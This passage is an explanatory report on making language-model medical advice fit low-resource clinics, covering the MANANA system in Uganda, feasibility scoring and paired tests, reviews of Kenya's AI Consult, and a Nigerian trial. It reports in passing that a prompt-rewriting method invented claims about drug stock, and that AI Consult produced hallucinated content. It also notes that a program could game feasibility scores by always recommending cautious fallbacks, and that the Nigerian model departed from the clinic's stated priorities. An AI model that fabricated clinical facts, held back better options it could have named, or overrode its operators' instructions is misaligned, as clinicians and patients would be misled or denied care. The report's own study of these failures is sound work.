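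*Questions to the user* can supply facts that no record contains. One of the neurologists who reviewed the Ugandan epilepsy cases suggested that health workers enter, before each visit, which drugs the clinic has and the patient can afford. Models can also ask for missing information, though some have done this poorly. ERNIE Bot's questions covered only 20% of the information that the researchers considered essential for a diagnosis. ChatGPT-4o reached 53% and DeepSeek R1 65%, both better than the clinicians' 37%, so the problem may be fading. Busy clinicians will still have limited patience for questions, so the software should first check whether someone has already given the answer.

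Users may well have already provided the missing information. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) collected 15,555 health conversations from ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and had another model rate their safety. About a quarter of the conversations that the model rated safe on their own were rated unsafe when it was also given what the same person had disclosed earlier. Advice to fast, for example, carries little risk for most adults but a serious risk for someone with an ulcer. These facts concern the user's health rather than a clinic's resources, but software with access to the earlier conversations could have looked them up instead of asking. ChatGPT may not have had that access.

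### Learning local practice from 50 patients

Local doctors know much about their hospital that nobody has written down, and their prescriptions reflect some of it. Rajesh and colleagues built a system called MANANA to learn from those prescriptions. They used the notes of 699 patients, nearly all of them children, from two Ugandan referral centres. For each visit, a language model read the notes up to the moment of prescribing and proposed three treatments, each using one or more of the study's ten anti-seizure drugs. The researchers counted the model's answer as correct if any of the three exactly matched the set of drugs the physician prescribed.

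Before building MANANA, the researchers had two paediatric neurologists examine how a model with an ordinary prompt went wrong. The sample was 60 visits by 20 patients, 13 of whom were chosen because the model's proposals didn't match the prescriptions. The neurologists still accepted the model's advice in 104 of 120 judgements. A mismatch between the model's proposal and the physician's prescription is therefore often a reasonable difference of opinion.

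Their comments describe seven recurring problems. In one, which the researchers call "drug availability blindness", the model recommended drugs that were hard to get locally and neglected those on the national formulary, the official list of medicines. One neurologist agreed with the model's reasoning but pointed out that doctors prescribed valproate more than levetiracetam because it was on the formulary and easier to find. The model also tended to treat any new seizure as a failure of the drugs, although an infection could have triggered it, and it avoided drug combinations that the physicians used.

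The other four problems could occur in any hospital. The model lost track of which drugs a child was still taking, misclassified seizures, failed to adjust for a growing child's weight and missed risky drug combinations. The appendix suggests that Western prescribing defaults caused only some of the model's errors, although the paper's summary attributes the errors to them.

The availability problem arose even though the model could choose only from the ten listed drugs. The list didn't indicate which of them a family would struggle to find. Information about the formulary did help. The researchers also built a system by hand in which several copies of the model each considered one aspect of a case. Removing the copy responsible for the local formulary reduced agreement with physicians in five of six comparisons, by up to 10 percentage points.

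MANANA learns its rules without a doctor's guidance, as follows:

1. A *predictor* reads a patient's notes and proposes three treatments.
2. An *inspector* compares them with what the physician prescribed, and writes a short report and a possible lesson.
3. After ten visits, an *architect* reviews all the lessons so far. It may add one rule to the predictor's instructions, but only if lessons from at least two visits support it.
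4. The predictor uses the new instructions for the next ten visits.

All three roles use the same model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with different prompts. Training took 15 rounds and covered 150 visits by 50 patients, so there can be at most 15 rules. One rule tells the predictor to continue a treatment that the patient tolerates unless the notes indicate that a change is needed. Another advises against stronger treatment after a single seizure brought on by fever. In a second version of MANANA, the architect creates a few specialists instead of rules, and each specialist looks for a particular kind of information in the notes.

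The next table compares this second version with a basic prompt and a prompt that doctors helped write, neither of which involved learning. All the learning took place at hospital A. The figures are the percentages of visits in which one of the three proposals matched the prescription.

| | Basic prompt | Doctors' prompt | MANANA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drug, hospital A, first visit | 44% | 78% | 90% |
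| One drug, hospital A, third visit | 59% | 90% | 97% |
| One drug, hospital B, first visit | 53% | 77% | 87% |
| One drug, hospital B, third visit | 58% | 84% | 93% |
| Several drugs, hospital A, first visit | 10% | 15% | 31% |
| Several drugs, hospital A, third visit | 30% | 42% | 73% |
| Several drugs, hospital B, first visit | 25% | 39% | 40% |
| Several drugs, hospital B, third visit | 30% | 54% | 70% |

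For patients on one drug, most of the improvement comes from the doctors' prompt, so a hospital without clean records could get much of the benefit by having its doctors write good instructions. Learning adds more for patients on several drugs, at least by the third visit.

The third-visit figures make every method look better than it is, because most patients stayed on the same drugs. Prescriptions were unchanged at 85% of second and third visits at hospital A and 77% at hospital B. A health worker would most want advice at the visits where the physician changed the drugs. At those visits, MANANA matched the new prescription 39% of the time at hospital A and 56% at hospital B, compared with 34% and 46% for the doctors' prompt.

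The rules carried over well to hospital B, which used different drugs in different proportions. For a simple statistical model trained on the same 50 patients, agreement on single-drug first visits fell from 71% at hospital A to 38% at hospital B. But specialist neurologists staff both hospitals, and a clinic without specialists may have no prescriptions worth learning from. Such a clinic would then have to borrow rules from a referral centre, which may stock drugs that the clinic doesn't.

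Rajesh and colleagues also tried giving the model the raw training cases instead of the rules. At hospital A's third visit, this produced 58% agreement, compared with 84.5% for the version of MANANA that learns a short list of rules. Long instructions again seem to have weakened the answers, though the difference was much smaller at some other visits.

Learned instructions can also contain made-up claims. TextGrad, an existing method that rewrites the whole prompt after each batch of cases, produced text that read like a guideline, with assumptions about stock and rankings of drugs by cost. The training data couldn't support these claims because it contained only notes and prescriptions. A local pharmacist or doctor should therefore review learned rules before anyone uses them, which is feasible when there are at most 15. The reviewer should also judge which rules reflect good medicine and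 which reflect only a shortage, since the system can't tell them apart.

### Passing uncertain cases to a specialist

MANANA also estimates a confidence level for its recommendations. Each round of learning produces a different version of the instructions. The system keeps the five that did best on 20 further patients and applies all five to each new case. A treatment's score depends on how many versions propose it, how highly they rank it and how well each version did on those 20 patients. If most versions rank the same treatment first, confidence is high. If they disagree, the system refers the case to a specialist.

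| Cases that the system keeps | Top choice matches, hospital A | Top choice matches, hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 75% |
| Most confident half | 90% | 95% |
| Most confident quarter | 96% | 99% |

These figures imply that the top choice matched in only about 50 to 55% of the less confident half, so the score separates easier cases from harder ones. But a clinic that handled only the confident half itself would have to refer half of its visits, and few specialists in Uganda could take on that many referrals. Many of the confident cases may also be children staying on the same drugs, with whom the clinic needed little help.

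The researchers don't think the score is ready for use. They chose the cut-offs after seeing the results, but a clinic would have to set its own in advance and check them as its patients changed. Even a high score predicts only what the physician would prescribe.

### Retraining, and models that switch context

Retraining, also called fine-tuning, changes the model itself. It needs carefully labelled data and a lot of computing power, and Li and colleagues warn that it can make a model worse at other tasks. Privacy rules often prevent a hospital from sharing a model trained on its patients' data, so one site can't easily build on another's work. Retraining is also a poor way to give a model facts that change, such as which drugs are in stock. It takes too much work to repeat whenever a delivery is late, while a pharmacist can correct a list of drugs in a minute.

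Training on general medical text doesn't supply local knowledge either. Rajesh and colleagues tested three medically trained models with the basic prompt. On single-drug first visits, the models matched the physician in 65 to 68% of cases at hospital A and 64 to 71% at hospital B. They did much better than the general model with the same prompt, but worse than the general model with the doctors' prompt. For this task, good instructions improved agreement with the physician more than medical training did, and they cost far less.

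In *Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Li, Zitnik and colleagues propose *context switching* to reduce this work. A model would adjust its reasoning at the time of use, without retraining, to suit the patient, the place and the information available. It might recommend treating someone in hospital where follow-up is hard to arrange, but sending the same patient home where follow-up is easier. If a scan were missing, it would rely more on laboratory results and notes.

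They say this would require data that record the setting as well as the patient, models that can detect a change of setting, and tests that measure how well a model adapts. Their paper proposes a vision and doesn't report results from a working system. The Ugandan audit supports their view that models often have the knowledge but fail to apply it, and the Gemini results show that current models already adapt in part when they receive the right guideline. But even a model that switched context perfectly would need a site profile or a person to tell it whether the ward currently has oxygen.

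### Guidelines with the fallback already written

A developer can give the model a resource-stratified guideline, in which experts have already chosen a fallback for each level of resources, so the model doesn't have to invent one. The Breast Health Global Initiative, an international programme, developed an influential guideline of this kind for breast cancer in the 2000s.

| Level | What it contains |
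|---|---|
| Basic | Services that any system of breast care needs in order to function |
| Limited | Services that bring large gains, such as better survival, at modest cost |
| Enhanced | Optional services that bring smaller gains or give patients more choice |
| Maximal | Services found in some rich countries, and a low priority elsewhere because of their cost |

For the basic level, the experts replaced the whole preferred plan for early breast cancer, so surgery there means removing the entire breast. An operation that preserves most of the breast normally requires radiotherapy afterwards, so the guideline makes it conditional on access to a radiotherapy machine. A program that only deleted the unavailable radiotherapy from the preferred plan would leave the patient with the smaller operation alone and a higher risk of the cancer returning in the breast.

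The National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres, publishes basic, core and enhanced versions of many of its full guidelines. A program can take the preferred option from the full guideline and the fallback from the version that matches the site's resources.

A program should give the model only the passages that apply to the site, which ordinary code can select by comparing the site profile with each level's requirements. It should do this separately for each recommendation, because few hospitals fit neatly into one level. Giving the model all the levels at once and leaving it to pick would recreate the conditions in which Gemini models did worse, with a long text full of instructions meant for other patients.

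Many diseases have no guidelines of this kind. When writing them, experts often have to assign treatments to levels of care by judgement, because few trials have compared the same treatment at different levels. The guidelines also need regular revision as prices fall and new drugs appear.

### What a good answer contains

An answer that fits the site should name the best feasible option, the preferred option if it is different, and when to refer the patient. Suppose a two-year-old arrives at a district hospital with a fever, drowsiness and a weak pulse but normal blood pressure, and doctors suspect sepsis. The site profile lists antibiotics, oxygen and fluids, but no intensive care bed is free. The software might use the 2026 children's sepsis guideline and the FEAST trial to give the following answer, which illustrates the layout and is not medical advice.

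| Part of the answer | Text |
|---|---|
| Best option here | Give antibiotics and maintenance fluid now, and oxygen if the child's level is low. Do not give a rapid bolus of fluid. |
| Preferred option with intensive care | Boluses of up to 40–60 ml/kg in the first hour, with checks after each. The evidence for this is weak. |
| Why they differ | No intensive care bed is free. In a trial at African hospitals without intensive care, children given boluses died more often than the others. |
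| Check first | Does the child have severe diarrhoea or severe malnutrition? The trial excluded such children, so they need a different plan. |
| When to refer | Phone the referral hospital now. Send the child if it has a bed and staff can give oxygen on the way. Phone again if breathing worsens or the child becomes harder to wake. |
| When to change the plan | If blood pressure falls too low, the guideline suggests boluses of up to 40 ml/kg even without intensive care. |

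The recommended action comes first because busy people may not read further. AI Consult's users could choose between long and short answers, and they chose the short one in 61% of uses.

Leaving out the preferred option would make the advice even shorter, but naming it lets the health worker correct the software. If an intensive care bed came free ten minutes ago, the doctor can see that the advice relies on an outdated fact. If the preferred option were left out, the same mistake would restrict treatment needlessly and nobody could detect it. Someone might read about the preferred treatment and attempt it without the supporting care, so the reason for avoiding it should appear right beside it.

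The software should copy doses and cut-offs directly from the guideline instead of having the model write them. Even when given exactly the right extract, the Gemini models sometimes followed a striking detail of the case and missed an explicit number. The model can still do the parts that need language, such as reading the notes and asking about diarrhoea if the notes don't mention it.

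## Scoring whether recommendations are feasible

After giving a language model a site profile and local guidelines, a developer still has to check whether its advice fits the site. Most tests of medical AI compare answers with a guideline or a doctor's opinion. A recommendation can pass such a test and still require a scanner the clinic doesn't have, so developers need to score feasibility separately.

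### Five measures

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible recommendations | Feasible recommendations ÷ all recommendations | One missing item can stop a whole plan |
| Feasible plans | Plans whose essential steps are all feasible ÷ all plans | A feasible plan can be a poor one |
| Outcome lost | Expected outcome of the best feasible option − expected outcome of following the advice | Nothing in principle, but few sites have the figures |
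| Needless restriction | Answers that recommend a lesser option ÷ cases in which a better one was available | Shortages that the program ignored |
| Stated fallback | Answers that give a fallback or say when to refer ÷ all answers | Whether the fallback is any good |

The first two measures can differ widely. Suppose 100 treatment plans have five essential steps each, and 50 of the 500 steps are infeasible. The share of feasible recommendations is 90% regardless of which plans contain the infeasible steps. But staff can carry out only 50 plans if each infeasible step is in a different plan, compared with 90 if all the infeasible steps are in the same ten plans.

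Neither measure detects advice that staff can follow but shouldn't. The hospitals in the FEAST trial had the fluid, so a program that recommended a rapid bolus for every child in shock would have scored perfectly on both. Outcome lost does detect this if someone can estimate the harm. For an infeasible recommendation, someone must also guess what staff would do instead. The patient loses very little if a nurse sees that a drug is out of stock and gives the next best one, but the loss may be serious if the nurse sends the family to look for the drug in town.

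Scorers need the site profile as it stood on the day of the recommendation, and three possible ratings: feasible, infeasible and unknown. If unknowns count as feasible, a program will score best at the clinics with the worst records, because those clinics have the most unknowns.

### Posing the same case twice

A program could make nearly all its recommendations feasible by never suggesting anything a small clinic might lack. A *paired test* detects this by presenting each case once with a resource available and once without it.

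1. Choose a case in which one resource changes the best option, such as a free intensive care bed for a child with sepsis.
2. Write two versions that differ only in the line about that resource.
3. Have local clinicians agree on the best feasible option for each version before anyone runs the model.
4. Run each version several times in separate conversations, because a language model can answer the same question differently.
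5. Score the two answers as a pair.

Suppose a developer runs 100 pairs, and 88 answers are feasible when the resource is absent. That looks good until the developer checks the other half of the test, where 15 answers withhold the better option even though the resource is present. If all the feasible answers were also the best ones available, the pairs might divide like this:

| | Right when the resource is absent | Wrong when it is absent |
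|---|---|---|
| Right when the resource is present | 75 | 10 |
| Wrong when it is present | 13 | 2 |

The program adapted correctly in 75 pairs. In 10 it recommended the preferred option whether or not the clinic could provide it, and in 13 it recommended the fallback even when the preferred option was available. The developer should publish the whole table, because the totals alone (88 correct with the resource absent and 85 with it present) are consistent with anywhere from 73 to 85 fully correct pairs. A program that always recommended the fallback would score 100 out of 100 when the resource was absent.

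Which error does more harm depends on how many of its patients a clinic can monitor. In the earlier example of treatments A and B, withholding A from patients whom staff can monitor means 9.2 fewer successes per 100 patients, while giving A to patients they can't monitor means 3.4 fewer. At those rates, the 15 needless restrictions would lose about 1.4 successes per 100 patients at a clinic that always has monitoring. The 12 infeasible answers would lose about 0.4 at a clinic that never has it, assuming staff went ahead with A. The infeasible answers do more harm only at clinics that can monitor fewer than about 23% of their patients.

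With only 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for a score of 88 runs from about 80% to 93%, so a program that scored 83 might be just as good. Testers should also include some pairs in which the changed resource is irrelevant, such as an X-ray machine for a child with ringworm. If the advice changes there too, some of the apparent adaptation in the other pairs is probably chance. A third version of each case could omit any mention of the resource, since real notes seldom mention that a drug has run out. The best response may then be to ask whether the resource is available.

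The closest existing test may be the set of American and international cases that Bergamaschi and colleagues gave to Gemini models. They had a model compare the two editions of the reference work, pick out substantive differences, such as a different first-line drug, and turn each one into a patient case with two reference answers. The paired answers differ by region rather than by the clinic's resources, but the same method could produce a resource test from a guideline with separate recommendations for basic and enhanced care. Their grading scale would also be useful because it distinguishes minor, moderate and major departures from the guideline, and a plan that omits a vitamin should lose fewer marks than one that omits a ventilator.

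### An expert review of 1,469 Kenyan records

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu and colleagues had Kenyan doctors review the advice that Penda Health's AI Consult gave between July and September 2024. The researchers drew a random sample, balanced by age, from visits in which the clinician had asked for the tool's long "comprehensive" answer. The 30 reviewers attended a half-day workshop and practised on 30 records that four other physicians had already scored. At least one reviewer then read each of the 1,469 remaining records, and a second read a random 10%. The reviewers relied mainly on guidelines approved by the Ministry of Health.

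The reviewers judged that 99% of the answers agreed with local guidelines. One question asked whether the answer suited the patient's social, cultural and economic circumstances and any limits on resources.

| Reviewers' judgement | Records |
|---|---|
| No limit described that called for an adapted answer | 1,153 |
| Adapted fully | 309 |
| Tried to adapt and failed | 2 |
| Did not acknowledge the context or try to adapt | 2 |
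| Not appropriate to the culture or context | 3 |

Seven answers (0.5%) failed. But 78% of the records described nothing for the tool to adapt to, so they are no evidence that it adapts. Among the other 316 records, the failure rate was 2.2% (95% confidence interval about 1% to 4.5%), which is still a good result.

The larger problem is that visit notes rarely mention what the pharmacy lacks, so a record can show no limit when the clinic has one. The reviewers worked from those notes and the tool's answer, so many of the 1,153 answers belong under "unknown". The review is good evidence that AI Consult usually accounts for limits that appear in the notes, but weak evidence of how often staff could have followed its advice.

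The result also depends on what the reviewers are asked. When they judged whether the diagnostic reasoning fitted the patient's context, including which diseases are common locally, they found 78 answers only partly aligned and seven not aligned. These 85 answers are 5.8% of the sample, more than ten times the share that failed the question about limits.

AI Consult flagged a blood oxygen reading of 95% as abnormal, although Nairobi is about 1,800 metres above sea level and the thinner air lowers blood oxygen in healthy people. Agweyu and colleagues count this among the tool's hallucinations, meaning fabricated or inaccurate content, which the reviewers found in 50 answers (3.4%). It is also a clear case of contextual bias, so at least one error of that kind was recorded under another heading. A clinic that acted on such warnings could waste oxygen or refer people who were well, so a site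 profile should include altitude.

The reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 answers (7.8%), and rated 37 of these major safety concerns. The most common problems were unsuitable drugs, in 54 answers, and failure to mention a critical alternative diagnosis, in 37. Only three answers were potentially harmful because they didn't suit the culture or context. Most of the others would probably have been just as unsafe in a well-equipped hospital.

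Clinicians' final notes fully reflected the harmful advice in 25 of the 115 cases and partly reflected it in 42, or 58% altogether. By contrast, Agweyu and colleagues reported that clinicians followed 22% of the beneficial advice. This comparison may mislead because the team's audit found that most cases rated as major concerns involved omissions, such as an answer that endorsed a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down. A clinician who changed nothing would then appear to have adopted harmful advice, whereas following helpful advice usually requires a change. Ten of the 37 major concerns also came from a single reviewer. Penda's follow-up checks found no patient harmed by the advice.

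### Why clinicians complained anyway

Obong'o and colleagues heard users complain about unavailable drugs, which is compatible with seven failures in 1,469 records. At that rate, the 56,050 visits in their study would produce about 270 failures, or 17 per clinic, enough that staff would remember them.

Clinicians also learn things that a reviewer can't, such as when the pharmacy can't supply a drug, which is a reason to have people judge feasibility on site as well as from records. The clinicians and reviewers were also mostly reading different answers, because the reviewers assessed only the comprehensive prompt, which accounted for 15% of uses.

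Agweyu and colleagues accept the complaint. They write that when advice was inappropriate, it was often because it called for tests the clinics didn't have or drugs that weren't on local lists. They also think these lapses do disproportionate damage, because a clinician who loses confidence in the tool may ignore its good advice too. In 362 cases, clinicians kept to a potentially harmful plan although the tool had offered helpful guidance. The study can't show how many of these cases were due to distrust.

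Penda's clinics have fairly complete supplies, laboratories and imaging. At an ordinary rural clinic, many more of the same recommendations would probably be infeasible.

### Whether existing tools test feasibility

GRADE is a system that guideline panels use to rate medical evidence and turn it into recommendations. *Developing Evidence to Decision Frameworks and an Interactive Evidence to Decision Tool* lists the twelve questions in GRADE's evidence-to-decision framework, including how large the resource requirements are and whether the option is feasible to implement. *Qualitative Evidence Synthesis (QES) for Guidelines* explains that when WHO writes a guideline, a technical team gathers evidence on such questions and the panel judges it before making a recommendation.

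GRADE tests the feasibility of a general recommendation meant for everyone the guideline covers, so a panel could reasonably call a CT scan feasible in a country where a third of district hospitals have no scanner. *Comparison of the Informed Health Choices Key Concepts Framework to other frameworks* cites a review that suggested broadening the feasibility question to include political and health-system factors. Even the broader question wouldn't cover what one clinic can do today. GRADE would help the clinicians who choose the reference answers for a paired test, but it wasn't designed to score a program's advice.

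OpenAI's *HealthBench* scores advice in 5,000 health conversations against 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a grading model checks whether an answer meets it. The score for a conversation is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

Two of HealthBench's seven themes come close to measuring whether recommendations are feasible. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes "global health" as a test of adapting advice to places with different resources, norms and diseases, and "context-seeking" as a test of asking for missing details. *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark* (Hisada, Endo and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 0.398 on global health and 0.377 on context-seeking, compared with 0.661 on emergency referrals. GPT-4.1 is a 2025 model, and newer models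 may do better.

HealthBench adds up points, so an answer can score well even if its recommendation is impossible to carry out. For example, if 6 of a case's 30 points are for choosing a treatment that the clinic can provide, an answer that recommends an unavailable treatment can still score 80%. *ClinConsensus*, which introduces a Chinese benchmark, uses a threshold instead. A similar rule could fail any answer whose main recommendation is infeasible.

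HealthBench's criteria can also penalize an answer for using local information. *Beyond the Rubric* (Dey, S et al., 2025) tested Myna Bolo, a chatbot that a Mumbai charity developed for women in an underserved community, on 330 of HealthBench's questions about sexual and reproductive health. The chatbot answered 244, and its scores were consistently low. When asked about the cost of a contraceptive coil, it gave pharmacy prices in rupees and explained that government hospitals fit one for free, but the criterion called for American insurance rules and a price in dollars.

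At least one of the low scores was fair. A woman who had felt depressed since giving birth two weeks earlier asked about medicines and home remedies. The chatbot suggested herbal tea, warm milk, meditation and seeing a doctor, but the criterion required examples of antidepressants. Dey and colleagues object that these drugs aren't available in India without a prescription, but the chatbot could still have told her that doctors can prescribe effective drugs for her condition. Dey and colleagues give examples of low scores they consider mistaken but don't count how many there were.

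Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, had a model adapt 79 HealthBench consultations to Japan, with local drugs, guidelines and emergency numbers, and had physicians correct the drafts. They then graded answers from 18 models against both the adapted criteria and a plain translation. The models' ranking changed fairly little, but verdicts flipped on 17.7% of the modified criteria, compared with 7.3% when the grader marked the same answers again. A hospital could therefore use the translated test to choose a model and still misjudge which answers are safe to follow locally.

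A related benchmark, HealthBench Professional, mainly tests correctness. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, found a supporting guideline passage for 881 of the benchmark's 985 clinical criteria. The original HealthBench also tests correctness, along with some ability to adapt. It doesn't pose the same case with and without a resource, so a model could score well on adapting by habitually giving cautious advice.

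The most realistic questions come from *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026). In Rwanda, 101 community health workers recorded questions about the kinds of patients they see, and local nurses accepted 5,609 of them. Senior Rwandan doctors rated answers to 506 questions on 11 five-point scales. The answers came from five language models and from local doctors and nurses. The models outscored the local clinicians on every scale, including "understanding of local context", which covers regional, cultural and resource-specific factors.

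A Rwandan doctor probably knows at least as much as a language model about what a Rwandan health centre can provide. Rutunda and colleagues think the raters favoured the models' longer, more structured answers, and an answer may gain marks for context just by discussing it. In their published example, a health worker asks how to help a woman who became distressed during commemorations of the 1994 genocide. The clinician replies that she needs a psychiatrist. Gemini 2's answer includes breathing exercises, a list of the kinds of facility that might offer mental health care and a question about what is available nearby.

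Here the model's answer does look easier to carry out. But the question didn't include what the nearest health centre offered, so a rater could judge only whether the answer seemed suited to Rwanda. The study therefore mostly tests correctness, with one broad scale that touches on feasibility. Its questions would suit a paired test. More than 1,100 are about malaria, and adding a line on whether rectal artesunate was in stock could turn many of those into pairs.

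### Why agreement with doctors is a weak measure

Researchers have often judged medical software by *concordance*, the share of cases in which its recommendation matches the doctor's choice. The method is easy to apply because the doctors' choices are already on file. It also seems to account for local limits, since doctors seldom prescribe what they can't get. Rajesh and colleagues used a version of this method for MANANA in Uganda.

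IBM's Watson for Oncology has the longest record of such studies. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* lists results from three countries:

| Country | Breast cancer | Lung cancer | Bowel cancer | Main reason given for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 93% | 96% | 81% colon, 93% rectal | None given |
| Thailand | 76% | 91% | 89% | Often regional guidelines |
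| China | 79% | 97% | 89% (stage II colon) | Economic constraints, for breast and lung |

*Artificial intelligence for strengthening healthcare systems in low- and middle-income countries* reports that agreement with Watson's suggestions across studies ranged from 12% to 96%, depending on the cancer. Some suggestions were too expensive or unavailable. Doctors considered others too aggressive or too inconvenient for the patient, or preferred a local alternative. Only some of these reasons concern feasibility, but a single agreement percentage combines them all.

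Disagreement can even mean that the local hospital had more options than the software. *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology* found 73.3% agreement among 165 patients at a Chinese lung cancer centre. In 28 of the mismatches, the patient had received icotinib or nedaplatin, drugs that China had approved and the United States had not, so Watson didn't offer them. Counting those cases as agreement would raise the figure to 90%. For metastatic breast cancer, local doctors had fewer options than the software. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* attributes the low agreement partly to limited access to a newer class of drugs, which China had not yet approved.

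That review also cites two studies of bowel cancer in which patients lived longer if their treatment matched Watson's advice. The stage of the disease could explain much of this link, since patients with advanced cancer had both lower agreement and shorter survival, so the studies may not show that agreement measures quality.

Doctors' choices are also an imperfect standard. Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system’s recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, examined 313 pairs of treatments at a private hospital in Bangkok, each made up of the treatment a patient had received and one that Watson recommended. The two treatments were identical in 166 pairs. For the other 147, a panel of the hospital's cancer specialists judged both treatments without knowing which was which.

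| Panel's judgement of the 147 mismatches | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both acceptable and roughly equal | 21 |
| Both acceptable, Watson's preferred | 18 |
| Both acceptable, the doctor's preferred | 14 |
| Only Watson's acceptable | 19 |
| Only the doctor's acceptable | 47 |
| Neither acceptable | 28 |

A concordance study would have counted all 147 disagreements against Watson. The panel found Watson's option acceptable in 72 of them, and better than the doctor's in 37. Watson still did worse overall, with 75 unacceptable options to the doctors' 47. Some of the doctors' choices may have looked poor only because practice had changed by the time the panel met.

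IBM paid for the study. The panel didn't review pairs in which Watson and the doctors made the same recommendation, so it couldn't detect errors they shared. A more basic problem for judging feasibility is that Suwanvecho and colleagues included only cases in which Watson's option was available in Thailand, which excluded infeasible recommendations before the comparison began.

Scoring a program by how often it agrees with doctors can also reward it for limiting its recommendations needlessly. If a hospital's doctors got used to an older drug during a long shortage of a newer one, a program that learns to match them will keep recommending the older drug after the newer one arrives. A hospital that relies on agreement should therefore ask the doctor, for each mismatch, whether the hospital could have provided the program's option and whether the doctor would have chosen it if it had been available.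 If the doctor wanted the option but the hospital couldn't provide it, the mismatch is a feasibility failure. If the hospital could have provided it and the doctor, on reflection, would have chosen it, the program was probably right.

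## Trials in working clinics

Software can give sensible, feasible advice without helping patients, because health workers may ignore it or patients may recover just as quickly without it. Researchers therefore have to study the software in use, ideally in a randomized trial. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, the expert review of the first AI Consult, called for such trials.

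Researchers also have to choose which outcomes to measure. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that some outcomes are easy to attribute to the software, while others, such as deaths, matter more but have many other causes. A changed prescription, for example, is easy to attribute to the software but may not have helped anyone.

### A second opinion in two Nigerian clinics

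Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested a language model at two private clinics in the city of Kano between January and May 2025. Each of the 660 patients went through the same steps:

1. A community health worker with a three-year diploma examined the patient and wrote a care plan.
2. The model commented on the plan, and the health worker revised it.
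3. A physician examined the same patient separately and provided the actual treatment.
4. Patients with relevant symptoms were offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia.
5. The physician graded the health worker's two plans without being told which was which.

Both plans were for the same patient, so differences between patients can't explain the results. But nobody received treatment based on a health worker's plan, so the study can't show whether staff would have carried out the advice or whether patients would have done better. Because of a software fault, physicians at first always saw the original plan before the revised one, so the grades cover only 450 later patients.

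Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, their diagnoses for 41% and their tests for 33%. In 95% of visits they said the model had helped them give better care, but the physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38%, while the number of tests the physicians considered useless rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

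The laboratory results provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

| | Malaria | Urinary infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a positive result | 15 | 15 | 49 |
| Tests in the original plans | 364 | 31 | 48 |
| Tests in the revised plans | 334 | 46 | 75 |
| Tests in the physicians' plans | 147 | 15 | 22 |
| Positive patients tested, original plans | 13 | 2 | 4 |
| Positive patients tested, revised plans | 12 | 3 | 5 |
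| Positive patients tested, physicians' plans | 9 | 3 | 4 |

The model led health workers to drop 30 malaria tests, which was probably sensible in the dry season, when malaria is rare. But only one of the 27 extra anaemia tests would have found anaemia, although 11% of the patients with a known result had it, so the extra tests went to the wrong people. The 15 extra urine tests would have found one infection. At about 50 US cents per test, finding it would cost $7.50, which could be good value if the tests don't lead to needless antibiotics.

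Telling a model what resources a clinic has doesn't ensure that it will use them well. The researchers had written the prompt to prevent excessive testing. It listed the seven tests the clinic could do, ruled out imaging, warned that patients rarely return, and told the model to recommend a test only when it was critical to diagnosis or treatment. The extra urine and anaemia tests were on the list, so they would have passed a feasibility check.

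### Did the health workers filter the advice?

The model recommended an average of 3.75 changes per patient, although the prompt asked for brief advice on the most important points. Abaluck and colleagues had another model, GPT-5, compare each recommendation with the physician's plan. About 53% would have moved the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the direction of the rest was unclear.

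Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations. They followed 37% of those that moved the plan closer to the physician's and 34% of those that moved it further away, so they barely distinguished between the two. For laboratory tests, the figures were 48% and 45%. They had been told in training that the model could be wrong and that they should adopt only advice they agreed with. These results are discouraging for any safeguard that relies on the user to reject bad advice.

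However, the physicians ordered tests for only four of the 49 patients with anaemia, so some advice that departed from their plans may have been right. This is less likely to be true of the advice in general, because the model's extra tests found so few cases.

Poor notes explain part of the problem. When the researchers reran the model with the physician's description of the patient instead of the health worker's, its advice on tests moved somewhat closer to the physician's choices. It still made more than one recommendation per patient that contradicted those choices, so better notes alone would not make its advice consistently useful.

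### Why two groups of doctors disagreed

Three academic physicians in Kano also reviewed the plans for 59 patients, two to a case, using the written notes and test results without meeting the patients. By their ratings, the model's advice cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points, from 63%. For the same 59 patients, the physicians who had examined the patients found a drop of only 4 points, which could easily be chance.

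Abaluck and colleagues traced the disagreement mainly to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model prompted health workers to address it, and the academics thought this would prevent much future harm. The on-site physicians gave the model less credit for this. They may have underestimated the long-term risk because they had less training. They may also have known that the patient had come in about something else and was unlikely to keep taking tablets for years.

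The prompt told the model to treat high blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of severe heart disease. In the paper's sample answer, the model still put blood pressure first for a patient with a painful leg. There was a medical reason for this, since the prescribed painkiller can raise blood pressure. But some of the improvement the academics saw may have come from the model departing from the clinic's priorities. Whether that was a fault depends on whether the clinic could follow up such patients, which a reviewer can't learn from a visit note.

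The researchers chose these 59 cases because the physicians' ratings showed serious harm or a large change between plans, so the cases can't show how much the two groups would disagree about ordinary patients.

### AI Consult's later version in Kenya

The second version of Penda Health's AI Consult runs on GPT-4o, which newer OpenAI models have since outperformed. It checks the record as the clinician types and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing but can reject the advice.

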